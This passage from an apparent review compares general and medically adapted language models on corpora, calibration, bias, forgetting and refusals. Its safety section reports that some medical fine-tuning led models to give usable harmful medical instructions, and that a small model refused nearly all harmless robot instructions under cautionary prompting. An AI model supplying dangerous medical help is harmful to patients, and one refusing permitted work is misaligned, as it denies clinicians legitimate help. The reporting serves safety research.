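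A prompt can also include worked examples. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that chooses examples suited to each question, has a general model generate its own reasoning, and combines its answers after shuffling the options. Medprompt matched or outperformed specialized fine-tuning on standard medical benchmarks, though exam questions may have been in the model's training data.

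Retrieval can miss the relevant passage, especially when nobody knows in advance which part of a long history matters. Saukkoriipi and colleagues avoided the search by putting the patient's entire record in the prompt, the longest of which was 26,739 tokens. Accuracy was generally somewhat lower on longer records, but those patients also had different cases and questions, so length may not have been the only cause.

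Neither method teaches a model patterns from thousands of other patients' outcomes, such as what tends to precede a readmission. Lang1's results suggest that fine-tuning on past cases can teach these patterns.

Much of what clinicians ask language models to do is relatively simple. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant at a Belgian university hospital that uses Qwen3-235B, a general model, with retrieval. The assistant runs on the hospital's own computers, inside the hospital's record system, and draws on patient data, internal and regional documents, and medical literature. In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors held 482 conversations with it, and 64% of them used it daily. Summaries, searches for information and drafts of notes made up more than 70% of the use.

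The hospital then opened the assistant to all staff. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations, or about three per user per month, compared with 17 per doctor in the pilot. Some of the drop may be because people joined partway through, and the pilot doctors were probably keener than most. More than half of clinicians used it at least weekly. These figures don't measure accuracy. Staff sent less feedback after the pilot, and Yuksel recommends automated monitoring because routine users may stop reporting problems.

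## Why the comparisons disagree, and whether adapted models are more reliable

Training on notes improved Lang1's predictions about patients, but most of the adapted models that Jeong and colleagues and Dada and colleagues tested did no better than their base models. Both findings can be correct. Lang1 was trained on hospital notes and then on labeled cases, and it was tested mostly on predicting what would happen to a patient. Most of the other models were trained on published papers.

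Fine-tuning also changes what a comparison measures. A prompted model's score reflects both its medical knowledge and how well it follows instructions. If researchers fine-tune both models on the same examples, both learn the required answer format, and most of the remaining difference comes from pretraining. This would explain why the adapted models in Jeong and colleagues' tests did worse on knowledge questions before fine-tuning but not after.

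### Model size and language

In April 2026, researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, tested whether adaptation lets a small model catch up with a larger general one. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, used software to pick out 7.3 million medical documents from the German web. They trained three chat models on this text, going through it twice, and merged each result with its base model. They tested the models on German versions of MedQA and three medical subjects from MMLU:

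| Model | Base model | Adapted and merged | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.5% | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 65.3% | 6.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 74.9% | 3.0 |

The largest and strongest model gained the least, and its gain could be due to chance because each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Adaptation narrowed the gap between the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the general 24-billion-parameter model from 12.9 points to 6.7. Much of the remaining gap was on MedQA, where the adapted Qwen scored 54.2% and the larger model 68.8%.

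The team also had GPT-4.1-mini compare the models' free-text answers in pairs. The adapted Qwen won 31% of its comparisons with the general 24-billion-parameter model, up from 9%, but still lost most of them. The adapted 24-billion-parameter model did worse than its base, perhaps because the team had not tuned the merging method for larger models. On these results, a hospital that can run only a small model has a reason to adapt it, but one with the hardware for a larger general model should use that instead.

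Part of the gain came from training on more German text, whether medical or not. The team trained another copy of Qwen on the same amount of ordinary German web text, less than 1% of which was medical. Before merging, the ordinary text raised the average by 2.6 points, while the medical text raised it by 5.8. Nearly half of the apparent benefit of medical training therefore came from more exposure to German, or from further training on good web text of any kind. On MedQA, the copy trained on ordinary text scored slightly higher. A study in English would probably show less of this effect, because general models have already been trained on so much English.

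### Notes against papers

Models trained on notes usually differ from models trained on papers in size, age and training method as well, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the text. In *Pretraining effective T5 generative models for clinical and biomedical applications*, Althabiti, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences by training five models from scratch using T5, a Google design that treats every task as turning one text into another. Each model had about 220 million parameters and trained for the same number of steps. Only the training text and the vocabulary (the set of tokens into which a model divides text) varied. The notes came from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and the abstracts from PubMed.

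The team then fine-tuned every model on each task. The first four score columns below are for tasks on clinical notes and reports, and the last is for finding drug interactions in published text. The first score column shows accuracy and the others show F1, all out of 100.

| Training text | Vocabulary | Does a statement follow from the note? | Relations between problems, tests and treatments | Questions on radiology reports | Follow-up instructions | Drug interactions |
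|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts (4.5 billion tokens) | Abstracts | 80.2 | 70.6 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 76.4 |
| Notes (2 billion) | Notes | 86.4 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| Both (6.5 billion) | Abstracts | 85.7 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Both (6.5 billion) | Notes | 86.5 | 77.2 | 72.3 | 68.0 | 81.5 |
| Both, plus full papers (20 billion) | Notes | 84.4 | 76.9 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 83.7 |

The notes model beat the abstracts model on all four clinical tasks with less than half as much text, but the two also had different vocabularies. With the vocabulary held constant, nearly all of the benefit on these tasks came from notes. Adding notes to abstracts raised the scores by 2.7 to 11.5 points, while adding abstracts to notes raised three of them by 0.3 points or less and the fourth by 2.5. Adding full papers, which tripled the size of the corpus, lowered all four slightly.

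The notes model also beat the abstracts model at finding drug interactions in published text, which is suspicious because the abstracts model should have been better at this. PubMedBERT, also trained only on abstracts, scored 82.4 on the same test. The abstracts model may just be weak, in which case the table overstates the benefit of adding notes. The fine-tuning settings don't explain the result, because the team chose them using the abstracts model.

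Three of the four clinical tasks use text from MIMIC, which is also the source of the training notes. All five models are small and were trained from scratch. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which text to choose for a small model, but it does not show that a large general model would gain as much from the same notes.

The best training method may depend on the text too. *The Word and the Way* compared ways of building German medical models from 1.8 billion words, 40% of them from MIMIC-IV notes machine-translated from English. Training from scratch worked well for highly specialized clinical text, while continued pretraining suited more ordinary medical writing. This may be because what a general model learns from normal sentences is less useful for text that has few of them.

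### Sounding medical before knowing more

In November 2026 the Fraunhofer group published a study that tracked how models changed during adaptation. Doll and colleagues trained eight Qwen chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, four from Qwen2.5 and four from Qwen3. Each model went once through the same 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. They saved 18 checkpoints (copies of the weights) from each run and merged each one with its base model before testing it. The tests included the German exam questions and 216 open-ended medical requests. For each request, GPT-5-mini chose between the checkpoint's answer and the base model's, or declared a tie.

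To measure how quickly each score improved, the team fitted a curve that rises steeply and then levels off:

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀) · (1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of training tokens in billions, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level the curve approaches, and τ sets the speed. The score reaches 90% of its total gain when e^(−x/τ) falls to 0.1, at x = τ · ln 10, or about 2.3τ. The team calculated the medians of 1.7 billion tokens for judged answer quality and 3.5 billion for exam accuracy this way. On a curve that takes 3.5 billion tokens to reach 90%, a model has made only about two-thirds of its gain by 1.7 billion.

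Exam accuracy followed no clear curve in two of the eight models, so the team left them out of the comparison. In five of the other six, judged quality leveled off before exam accuracy did. The median difference was 1.5 billion tokens, but its exact size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.9 billion (p = 0.06).

Other measurements suggest that the early gains were mostly in style. The judge's scores for factual accuracy, unlike those for clarity, kept rising until the end of training and followed the exam results closely. The team also compared how often each checkpoint and the base model used each token in their answers, which requires no judge. The shift in word choice was 90% complete after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens, close to the figure for judged quality.

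A model probably learns style faster than facts because style is in almost every document. A dosing rule for apixaban might appear in only 50 of the 7.3 million documents. After a fifth of the corpus, the model would have processed that rule about ten times, and medical phrasing in more than a million documents. If training stopped there, the model could sound like a doctor but have learned few new medical facts. Doll and colleagues warn of a similar problem when developers use a judging model's preferences as a training reward, because the reward would favor medical style before medical facts.

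HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, gave the least favorable results. Only the two models with the clearest exam gains, out of eight, scored higher than their base models. The test used 180 conversations, most of them machine-translated, so small differences mean little. Still, most of these models had learned to write answers that another language model preferred without getting better at meeting the physicians' criteria.

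Adaptation changed the newer Qwen3 models less than the Qwen2.5 models, and the largest Qwen3 model scored slightly below its base model in judged quality. This fits the view that adaptation adds less as general models improve. However, Doll and colleagues cite a study of Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text in which the advantage of specialized models grew with model size. In their own study, adaptation brought the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 much closer to the general 14-billion-parameter version, raising its judged score against that model from 0.26 to 0.46. That run took 31 hours on eight graphics processors, so many hospitals could adapt a model of this size.

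### Invented facts and confidence

A model can be accurate without being reliable. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 general models on 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians. Each model had to question a patient, order suitable tests and record a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases, but in only 29.4% of all cases did it also ask every question and take every action that a clinician considered necessary.

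Medical training might reduce invented facts. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) attributes these errors partly to overconfidence and partly to gaps in training data, for example on rare diseases and new treatments. Medical text could fill some of these gaps. The April study by Doll and colleagues compared adapted models with their base models, using GPT-4.1 to check 216 answers from each for 14 kinds of fault. After adaptation, the two 7-billion-parameter models less often invented facts, contradicted themselves or sounded overconfident. The 24-billion-parameter model had few faults before or after adaptation.

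Despite these improvements, the small models' answers became wordier, and the adapted Mistral mixed languages in 207 of its 216 answers, compared with 12 before adaptation. No clinician checked the answers, and GPT-4.1 could have missed invented facts that matched its own errors.

Findings on overconfidence differ when researchers measure it from a model's probabilities instead of its wording. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. The models had to choose the right definition for a term from a health record and decide whether a term was jargon that a layperson would not understand. UltraMedical scored 74.1% on definitions and Llama 76.1%, a difference within the margin of error. UltraMedical scored 53.1% on recognizing jargon, significantly below Llama's 58.8%. It was also more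 overconfident on both tasks, and its overconfidence was greatest on the answers to which it assigned the highest probabilities.

On 565 of the jargon questions, one model was right and the other wrong. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 of these, and in all but one it labeled an ordinary term as jargon. When the models disagreed, UltraMedical's raw scores for the two options differed by an average of 3.04, compared with 1.64 for Llama. A difference of m gives the preferred option a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so these averages correspond to about 95% and 84%. Keng and Sun found that largely the same parts of the network handled jargon in both models, and that fine-tuning had mainly strengthened the parts that favor the answer "jargon".

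Overconfidence is fairly easy to reduce if a hospital has some labeled examples. In temperature scaling, software divides all of a model's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. Dividing by 2, for instance, would reduce a score difference of 3.04 to 1.52 and a probability of 95% to 82%, without changing the answer. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error in two overconfident open models.

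The same paper cautions that a low calibration error does not make a model's confidence useful. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always gives a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor could not use its confidence to tell which answers to check.

Other evidence on calibration is mixed. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found medical models better calibrated than general ones overall, although Meditron-7B was overconfident in the middle of its range. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found an average calibration error of 44.3% for a medical model and 27.7% for a general one. Neither study matched the medical models with their own base models, so other differences could explain either result. Keng and Sun's comparison is cleaner, but it covers only one pair of models and one kind of task. The April study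 and Keng and Sun's may disagree about overconfidence partly because one used continued pretraining and the other used fine-tuning.

### Reworded questions and forgotten skills

There is less evidence on rewording. Studies by Saukkoriipi and colleagues and by Jeong and colleagues found that wording or format can change a model's results, but neither shows whether medical training makes answers more stable or less.

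An adapted model's behavior can change sharply with the prompt. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested language models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot. The smallest MedGemma model refused 7.0% of harmless instructions, but 96.3% after the researchers added reminders to the prompt that it should be a responsible AI. This is one extreme case, and medical training may not have caused it.

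Forgetting is better documented. In the November study, Doll and colleagues gave each model German tests of general knowledge, science, everyday reasoning and school mathematics before and after adaptation. Mathematics scores fell most. Before merging, they had dropped in seven of the eight models, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 going from 71.2% to 57.9%.

Merging the adapted weights with the original weights mostly reversed the damage. The merged 4-billion-parameter model scored 72.2% in mathematics, slightly above its base model. Six of the eight merged models did better in mathematics than their base models, and all eight had a higher average across the general tests. Some of this improvement may again come from extra training in German. The HealthBench results also suggest that tests with fixed answers can miss a decline in how models handle conversations.

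### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and later training can undo this even if the new text is harmless. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 requests for dangerous medical help, many presented as clinical or educational questions. A GPT-5 model judged whether each response contained anything unsafe and whether it gave instructions someone could act on.

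| Model | Kind | Unsafe responses | Responses with usable harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Medical-Finetuned | Medical | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Aloe Beta 8B | Medical | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | Medical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Aloe Beta 7B | Medical | 22.6% | 19.1% |

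UltraMedical is alarming, but the other rows show that medical training can have a much smaller effect. Much depends on the method and on how safe the original model was. The increase to 4.8%, which Li and colleagues call small, is still a tripling, from about 18 unsafe responses to 53.

Nakao and Takemoto found no consistent effect. They gave the simulated robot 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models were safer. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.451). Here UltraMedical was safer than Llama, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found.

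The most likely explanation is that the general Llama models already refused few requests in the robot test, so adaptation could not reduce their refusals much. As a family, they violated medical ethics in about 81% of cases in that test, whereas Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly everything dangerous in Li and colleagues' test. A safety result from one setting may therefore not hold in another.

Controlled training experiments help separate the causes of the disagreement. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning, such as training Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA, can weaken refusals. By contrast, *MedRiskEval* (2025) found that the small medical models in the MediPhi family were about as safe as their base model and refused almost all unsafe requests in a general test.

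Fine-tuning can also make models safer if the examples are chosen for that purpose. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) shows sample responses in which four base models accepted a dangerous healthcare request and their fine-tuned versions mostly refused it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite training answers to be safer and more cautious. Training on medically wrong advice is a separate danger.

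Adding an outside filter is a poor substitute. Li and colleagues put one, Llama Guard, in front of Llama 3.1 8B. Unsafe responses fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for offering safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100 because the filter blocked the requests. It also blocked 7.4% of harmless clinical questions.

### The experiment that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would change the training text and keep everything else the same. Researchers would take small and large versions of a strong open general model from 2026 and make five copies of each. One copy would be left as it is, and the other four would each train on the same amount of one kind of text: hospital notes, published medical text, recorded consultations or ordinary web text. The web-text copy is needed to separate the effect of medical text from the effect of more training. All the copies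 would then go through the same instruction training, so that none lost points for answering in the wrong format.

The researchers would test every copy with prompting alone, and again after fine-tuning on 100 and on 10,000 labeled cases, with and without retrieval. The test records should come from a hospital that supplied no training text and should be more recent than all of it. The tests would need to cover:

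- predictions such as readmission, scored for both ranking and calibration
- summaries and answers in which clinicians count the invented facts without knowing which model wrote them
- whole consultations of the KlinikeBench kind
- the same questions in several wordings, to see how often the answer changes
- harmful requests that the model should refuse, and similar harmless ones that it should answer

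Repeating each training run would show how much the scores vary by chance.

If the copy pretrained on notes still beat the copy pretrained on web text after both were fine-tuned on 10,000 cases, even large hospitals would have good reason to pretrain on notes. If it won only when they were fine-tuned on 100 cases, the benefit would be limited to rare diseases and small hospitals. If pretraining on notes, papers or consultations gave no benefit once the model had retrieval and some fine-tuning, the supporters of general models would be right. An adapted copy that scored higher but invented more facts or refused fewer dangerous requests would need to be fixed before any hospital used it.

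Access to data is a bigger obstacle than cost. The experiment requires one organization that holds large collections of both notes and recorded consultations, and a second hospital willing to test the models on its own patients' records.

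## What the corpora leave out

Even if hospitals opened their records, the notes would describe only the people they had treated, in the shorthand of their own staff. Some gaps in a corpus do little harm, because the model learns the missing information elsewhere or a user can put it in the prompt. Others make the model less accurate for particular hospitals or patients, often with little effect on its average score.

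### The language of the clinic

A general model has to learn medical shorthand mostly from the web. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, measured how often web corpora explain it. They took abbreviations from MIMIC-IV discharge notes and counted the documents containing them in three public corpora. Raw counts are misleading because "CA", for example, can mean cancer or California. GPT-4o therefore read up to 500 documents for each count and judged whether the abbreviation had its clinical meaning. The final estimate is the larger of two numbers:

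N = max(r/n · B, s/m · C)

B is the number of documents that contain both the abbreviation and its full form, and r of the n documents sampled from these use the abbreviation in that sense. C is the number of documents that contain the abbreviation, whether or not they spell it out, and s of the m documents sampled from these use it in a clinical sense.

For "ppx", meaning prophylaxis or preventive treatment, the estimate for the Dolma corpus is 594 documents. To see how the formula could produce this number, suppose that 900 documents contain both "ppx" and "prophylaxis", and that 330 of 500 sampled documents use the abbreviation that way. This gives 0.66 × 900 = 594. Suppose also that 20,000 documents contain "ppx" and 10 of 500 sampled use it clinically, which gives 0.02 × 20,000 = 400. The larger number is 594. (Only the result is real.)

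Training corpora seldom explain some abbreviations that clinicians use often. MIMIC-IV discharge notes use "ppx" (prophylaxis) 20,231 times. The mismatch is far worse for "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable), which occurs 10,766 times in the notes but is explained in only about 12 documents in Dolma and none in the other two corpora. "GBM" (glioblastoma, a brain cancer) shows the reverse, with 1,824 uses in the notes and about 204,000 documents in Dolma. People write online about diseases but have little reason to write that a patient has no fever. Across 100 abbreviations, the rank correlation between uses in the notes and documents in Dolma was only 0.15, which could be chance.

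These gaps affect what models know. On an older set of note excerpts, models were more accurate on abbreviations that their training corpora explained more often, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.72. Jia and colleagues also wrote a new test, MedLingo, which asks for the meaning of 100 pieces of shorthand with very little context. Here are the scores of five adapted models and their base models:

| Adapted model | Score | Base model | Base model's score |
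|---|---|---|---|
| Me-LLaMA 13B | 0.84 | Llama 2 13B | 0.61 |
| Meditron 70B | 0.81 | Llama 2 70B | 0.73 |
| Clinical Camel 70B | 0.80 | Llama 2 70B | 0.73 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 0.80 | Llama 3 70B | 0.83 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.64 | Llama 3 8B | 0.64 |

Me-LLaMA, which was trained on notes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, gained the most. It did especially well on shorthand that is common in notes but rare online. This is good evidence that notes can fill the gap, although the test's shorthand came from the same Boston hospital as the training notes. Meditron and Clinical Camel gained so little that, with only 100 questions, the improvement could be due to chance. Neither model built on Llama 3 improved, which fits the view that adaptation adds less to stronger models. OpenBioLLM's training text may also have contained few notes, so its results are weak evidence of what notes would add to Llama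 3.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024, scored 0.96 and was the only general model to expand "AVSS" correctly. It was also one of three models that judged the answers, but the researchers settled disagreements by hand. Its developer, Anthropic, does not publish the training corpus, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model learned the shorthand from a few web pages or from clinical text. Either way, a hospital that can use a leading commercial model has little reason to train its own just to expand abbreviations. Current models need a harder test, with shorthand from several hospitals, because a 2024 model missed only four questions on this one.

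Besides knowing what abbreviations mean, a model has to interpret the numbers in clinical text. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested 17 models on this and found that abbreviations and missing units could make their answers substantially worse. Medical fine-tuning sometimes reduced accuracy, particularly when the model had to compare values. The invented note on the woman taking apixaban also omits the unit, giving her creatinine only as "Cr 1.1".

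The paper recommends adding abbreviations, non-standard formats and more comparison exercises to training corpora. A developer who keeps only journal articles would lose many explanations of the abbreviations. For a typical item in MedLingo, research publications made up only a third of the Dolma documents that explained it. The best source varied widely: patient forums supplied 61% of the documents for "Abx" (antibiotics), and medical encyclopedias supplied 47% of those for "EOMI", a normal result on an eye examination.

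### The hospital where the notes were written

Some shorthand is unique to one hospital. *Clinical document corpora* (Hahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model trained on letters from one of three German eye departments assigned diagnosis codes in the other two. It was mostly accurate for common eye disorders, but its accuracy varied considerably for others, especially rare diseases. The departments also used abbreviations that outsiders would not understand, which Hahn calls local "dialects". A larger general corpus is unlikely to help with these, but a hospital could put its own glossary in the prompt.

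For years, most clinical language models learned from a single hospital's notes. Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models*, reviewed 84 models built for health records, 50 of which processed text. Almost all of the models trained on clinical text used MIMIC-III, and almost all of those trained on biomedical text used PubMed. Together these sources held about 18.5 billion words. Developers had not tested about half of the text models on clinical text. MIMIC-III's notes end in 2012, the year US regulators approved apixaban for atrial fibrillation, so a model trained on them would have learned almost nothing about how doctors use the drug. The Florida and NYU corpora are much larger, but each also comes from a single health system.

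Variation within a single health system can be large too. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, took the pretrained weights of NYUTron, the earlier NYU model, and fine-tuned them on admission notes from the system's four hospitals to predict readmission within 30 days. They then tested the model on new patients from the second half of 2021. As a possible remedy, they also fine-tuned a separate copy for each hospital on its own notes alone:

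| Hospital | Fine-tuning notes | AUROC, trained on all four | AUROC, trained locally | Calibration error, all four | Calibration error, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

At the smallest hospital, the shared model's ranking was almost random. Its overall AUROC of 0.736 does not reflect this, because that hospital supplied just 2% of the fine-tuning notes.

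Unfamiliar language does not seem to explain why what the model learned about readmission at the large hospitals did not carry over to the smallest. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between when it fills in a hidden one. On the later notes it was about 3 at all four hospitals, so the model predicted their wording equally well.

The number of notes explains only part of the difference. When the researchers gave the model equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2, it still did better at Hospital 1. The notes' dates, or whether the model had already seen the patients, may also matter. At Hospital 4, the shared model's AUROC was 0.709 on randomly chosen notes from the training period, but 0.512 on later notes from new patients. Hospital 4 probably also had few test notes, which makes its scores less certain.

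Local fine-tuning helped the two small hospitals, improving calibration more than ranking. But an AUROC of 0.572 is still too low to be useful. Adding similar notes from the other hospitals made predictions for new patients slightly worse.

Such failures are not inevitable, since Lang1 transferred well from New York to Boston. But a model should still be tested separately at every hospital that will use it, even within the same system.

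### Patients who leave little text

People who cannot afford a doctor, or live far from one, have few clinical notes. If the woman on apixaban had skipped her appointments as well as her evening tablets, the corpus would contain nothing about either. Her next note might be from an emergency department after a stroke.

Unequal testing also distorts the records of people who do get care. Suppose a disease affects 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000, but doctors order fewer tests for the second group, so they diagnose 90 cases in the first and 60 in the second. The records show rates of 9% and 6%, so a model trained on them will underestimate the risk in the second group. The model will still look well calibrated on new records from the same hospital, because those records miss cases at the same rates.

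According to TechTarget, University of Michigan researchers thought that part of this kind of bias came from hospital admissions, because doctors were less likely to judge Black patients ill and admit them than white patients. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said that adjusting for such factors is standard in statistics but that AI developers don't typically do it before training models. The adjustment requires some record of who was tested, and it cannot account for people who never came to the hospital.

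A model can predict poorly for a group of patients even when it has been trained on many of their notes. In Rahman and colleagues' study, patients over 60 supplied about half of the fine-tuning notes, but the model's AUROC for them was 0.648, compared with 0.808 for adults aged 18 to 35. It was 0.748 for patients with few chronic diseases and 0.581 for those with the most, and 0.652 for patients with government insurance and 0.764 for those with private insurance. Some of these differences probably come from the task itself, because nearly all very sick patients are at high risk, which makes them hard to rank. The model's calibration for them was no worse than for healthier people.

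The model's AUROC was similar for Black patients (0.717) and white patients (0.727). It was lowest, at 0.578, for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who had only 704 notes. But it was highest for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who had only 1,068, so scores for groups this small are unreliable, whether high or low. More notes would at least show whether the model does worse for some of these groups.

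#### Does medical literature treat patients more evenly?

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) tested whether published papers, which do not depend on one hospital's patients, are a fairer source. They trained three types of small model from scratch on HC4, an English corpus of 89 billion tokens, mainly from research articles and abstracts. They did the same with equal amounts of text from each of two general web corpora.

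The researchers took exam cases about patients in pain and had GPT-4o write versions that differed only in the patient's ethnicity, gender or age, plus a version without those details. For each drug, they compared the probability that a model would name it in a group's version with the probability in the version without those details. A group's score is the number of drugs that became significantly more likely minus the number that became significantly less likely. For instance, if five opioids became more likely and one less likely, the score would be +4.

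Training on medical literature changed the biases without removing them. Two of the three HC4 models favored opioids for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients. For Black patients, the HC4 models tended to make pain relief more likely and the web models less likely. The HC4 models made opioids much less likely for elderly patients and more likely for children. Mentioning either gender mostly raised the scores, which suggests that some of the effect comes from adding any detail about the patient.

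The test compares each group with an unlabeled patient, not with correct treatment. A lower probability of opioids for an elderly patient could reflect sensible caution, but a higher probability for a child is harder to defend. The score also doesn't measure the size of each change. All nine models had fewer than 180 million parameters, and Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of these effects to shrink in larger ones. The experiment is evidence that choosing medical text for training does not by itself make a model fair, but it can't show how a current model would prescribe.

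In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared The Pile with public health statistics. They counted how often the corpus mentions each of 89 diseases near words for ethnic groups and genders. Among the ethnic groups, White people were mentioned most often for 87 of the diseases. The researchers also had US survey data on how common 15 of the diseases are in each group, and in those data Indigenous people often had the highest rates.

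They then measured how probable various models found sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups for each disease. To compare these rankings with the real ones, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five groups form ten pairs. If a model orders six pairs correctly and four incorrectly, τ is 0.2. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random rankings average 0. Models trained only on The Pile scored close to 0. Among the other models tested, including Llama 3, the median was −0.05 and none exceeded 0.33. Medical pretraining did not help. Meditron's rankings differed noticeably from those of its base model, Llama 2, but were no more accurate.

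The comparison exaggerates the problem for ethnicity. The survey data are rates, such as cases per 10,000 people, but mentions in a corpus are totals. White people are the largest group in the United States, so most patients with a disease may be white even if it is more common among Indigenous people. The test sentence is also about who the patients "usually" are, which depends on totals. In addition, the software counted phrases such as "white blood cells" as mentions of white people. These objections do not explain the results for gender, where τ was also close to 0, because men and women are about equally numerous.

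The counts in the corpus do not fully explain the models' rankings. The Pile mentions Indigenous people second least often for 86 of the diseases, but the models trained on it usually rank Hispanic people second lowest. Rebalancing the mentions might therefore change a model less than a developer would expect. When a diagnosis depends on how common a disease is in a particular group, it is safer to put the actual rate in the prompt.

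### Countries without open records

German hospitals have produced plenty of clinical text, but outsiders can use very little of it. Hahn found 32 distinct collections of real German clinical documents. In January 2025, 27 of them were not available outside their institutions. The largest has about 25 million documents and 3 billion tokens.

Even the other five are less open than they sound. One requires private negotiation, another was still being built, and a third contains doctors' explanations of their risk estimates for kidney patients instead of ordinary notes. Only two were available under a standard agreement. BRONCO consists of 200 discharge summaries with their sentences shuffled to protect patients, so a model cannot learn from it how an illness develops. CARDIO:DE has 500 cardiology letters with their structure intact, about a million tokens in total. That is enough for testing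 a model or fine-tuning it on a narrow task, but far too little for pretraining.

Researchers have tried three ways around this:

- **Translating American notes.** One team machine-translated 695 million tokens of MIMIC-III into German. This supplies a lot of text, but the notes still describe American patients and follow American habits of documentation.
- **Sharing a model instead of its training text.** Several German groups have done this. Other hospitals benefit without receiving the notes, though the privacy risk does not disappear.
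- **Asking patients for consent.** GeMTeX, a national project, aims to collect more than 150,000 documents from six hospitals this way. It is slow, but it would provide real German notes from several places.

Nobody has measured properly how much translated notes help. The main experiment mixed them with translated research abstracts, so it cannot separate the two.

Countries whose hospitals have little computing power usually have to rely on models trained elsewhere. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, tested how well such models handle notes from a network of cancer hospitals in Pakistan. Clinicians labeled 200 notes, marking every medical problem, test and treatment. The team fine-tuned four medical models on American notes and, separately, on 120 of the Pakistani ones. GPT-3.5, a general model that is now long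 obsolete, received only prompts. The scores are F1:

| Model | Fine-tuned on US notes, tested on US notes | Fine-tuned on US notes, tested on Pakistani notes | Fine-tuned and tested on Pakistani notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.838 | 0.580 | 0.782 |
| BioMegatron | 0.866 | 0.711 | 0.833 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.814 |
| BioBERT | 0.867 | 0.697 | 0.832 |

GPT-3.5 scored 0.767 on the American notes and 0.910 on the Pakistani ones, where it beat every medical model, even those fine-tuned locally. But three of the locally fine-tuned models did better than GPT-3.5 at finding nine kinds of detail about drugs, such as dose and frequency. All four locally fine-tuned models also did better at answering questions about the notes, although answers on that task score higher when their wording matches the reference answer, which models learn to do through fine-tuning.

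Hasheminasab and colleagues attribute the drop in Pakistan to training data that underrepresent populations like Pakistan's. That may be part of the explanation, but different people labeled the American and Pakistani notes. If one team marks "severe chest pain" as a problem and the other marks only "chest pain", a model trained on the first team's labels will lose points on the second team's notes even when it finds the right problem. GPT-3.5's high score also suggests that the Pakistani notes were not especially hard. A fairer test of whether the country matters would add a second American hospital and have the same clinicians label all the notes.

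Whatever caused the drop, fine-tuning on the local notes remedied it cheaply. Each model took about an hour and a half on one rented graphics processor, far less than pretraining would take. The clinicians' time cost more, since six of them worked on the labels. A hospital needs some labeled notes anyway to test whether a model works there, and it could first use them to check whether a current general model needs fine-tuning at all.

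## Errors and false claims in the training text

A hospital that trains a model on its own notes also trains it on the mistakes in those notes. A sentence that appears ten times in the corpus counts ten times in the loss, whether or not it is true. An error's effect on the model therefore depends partly on how often people have repeated it.

### Copied notes

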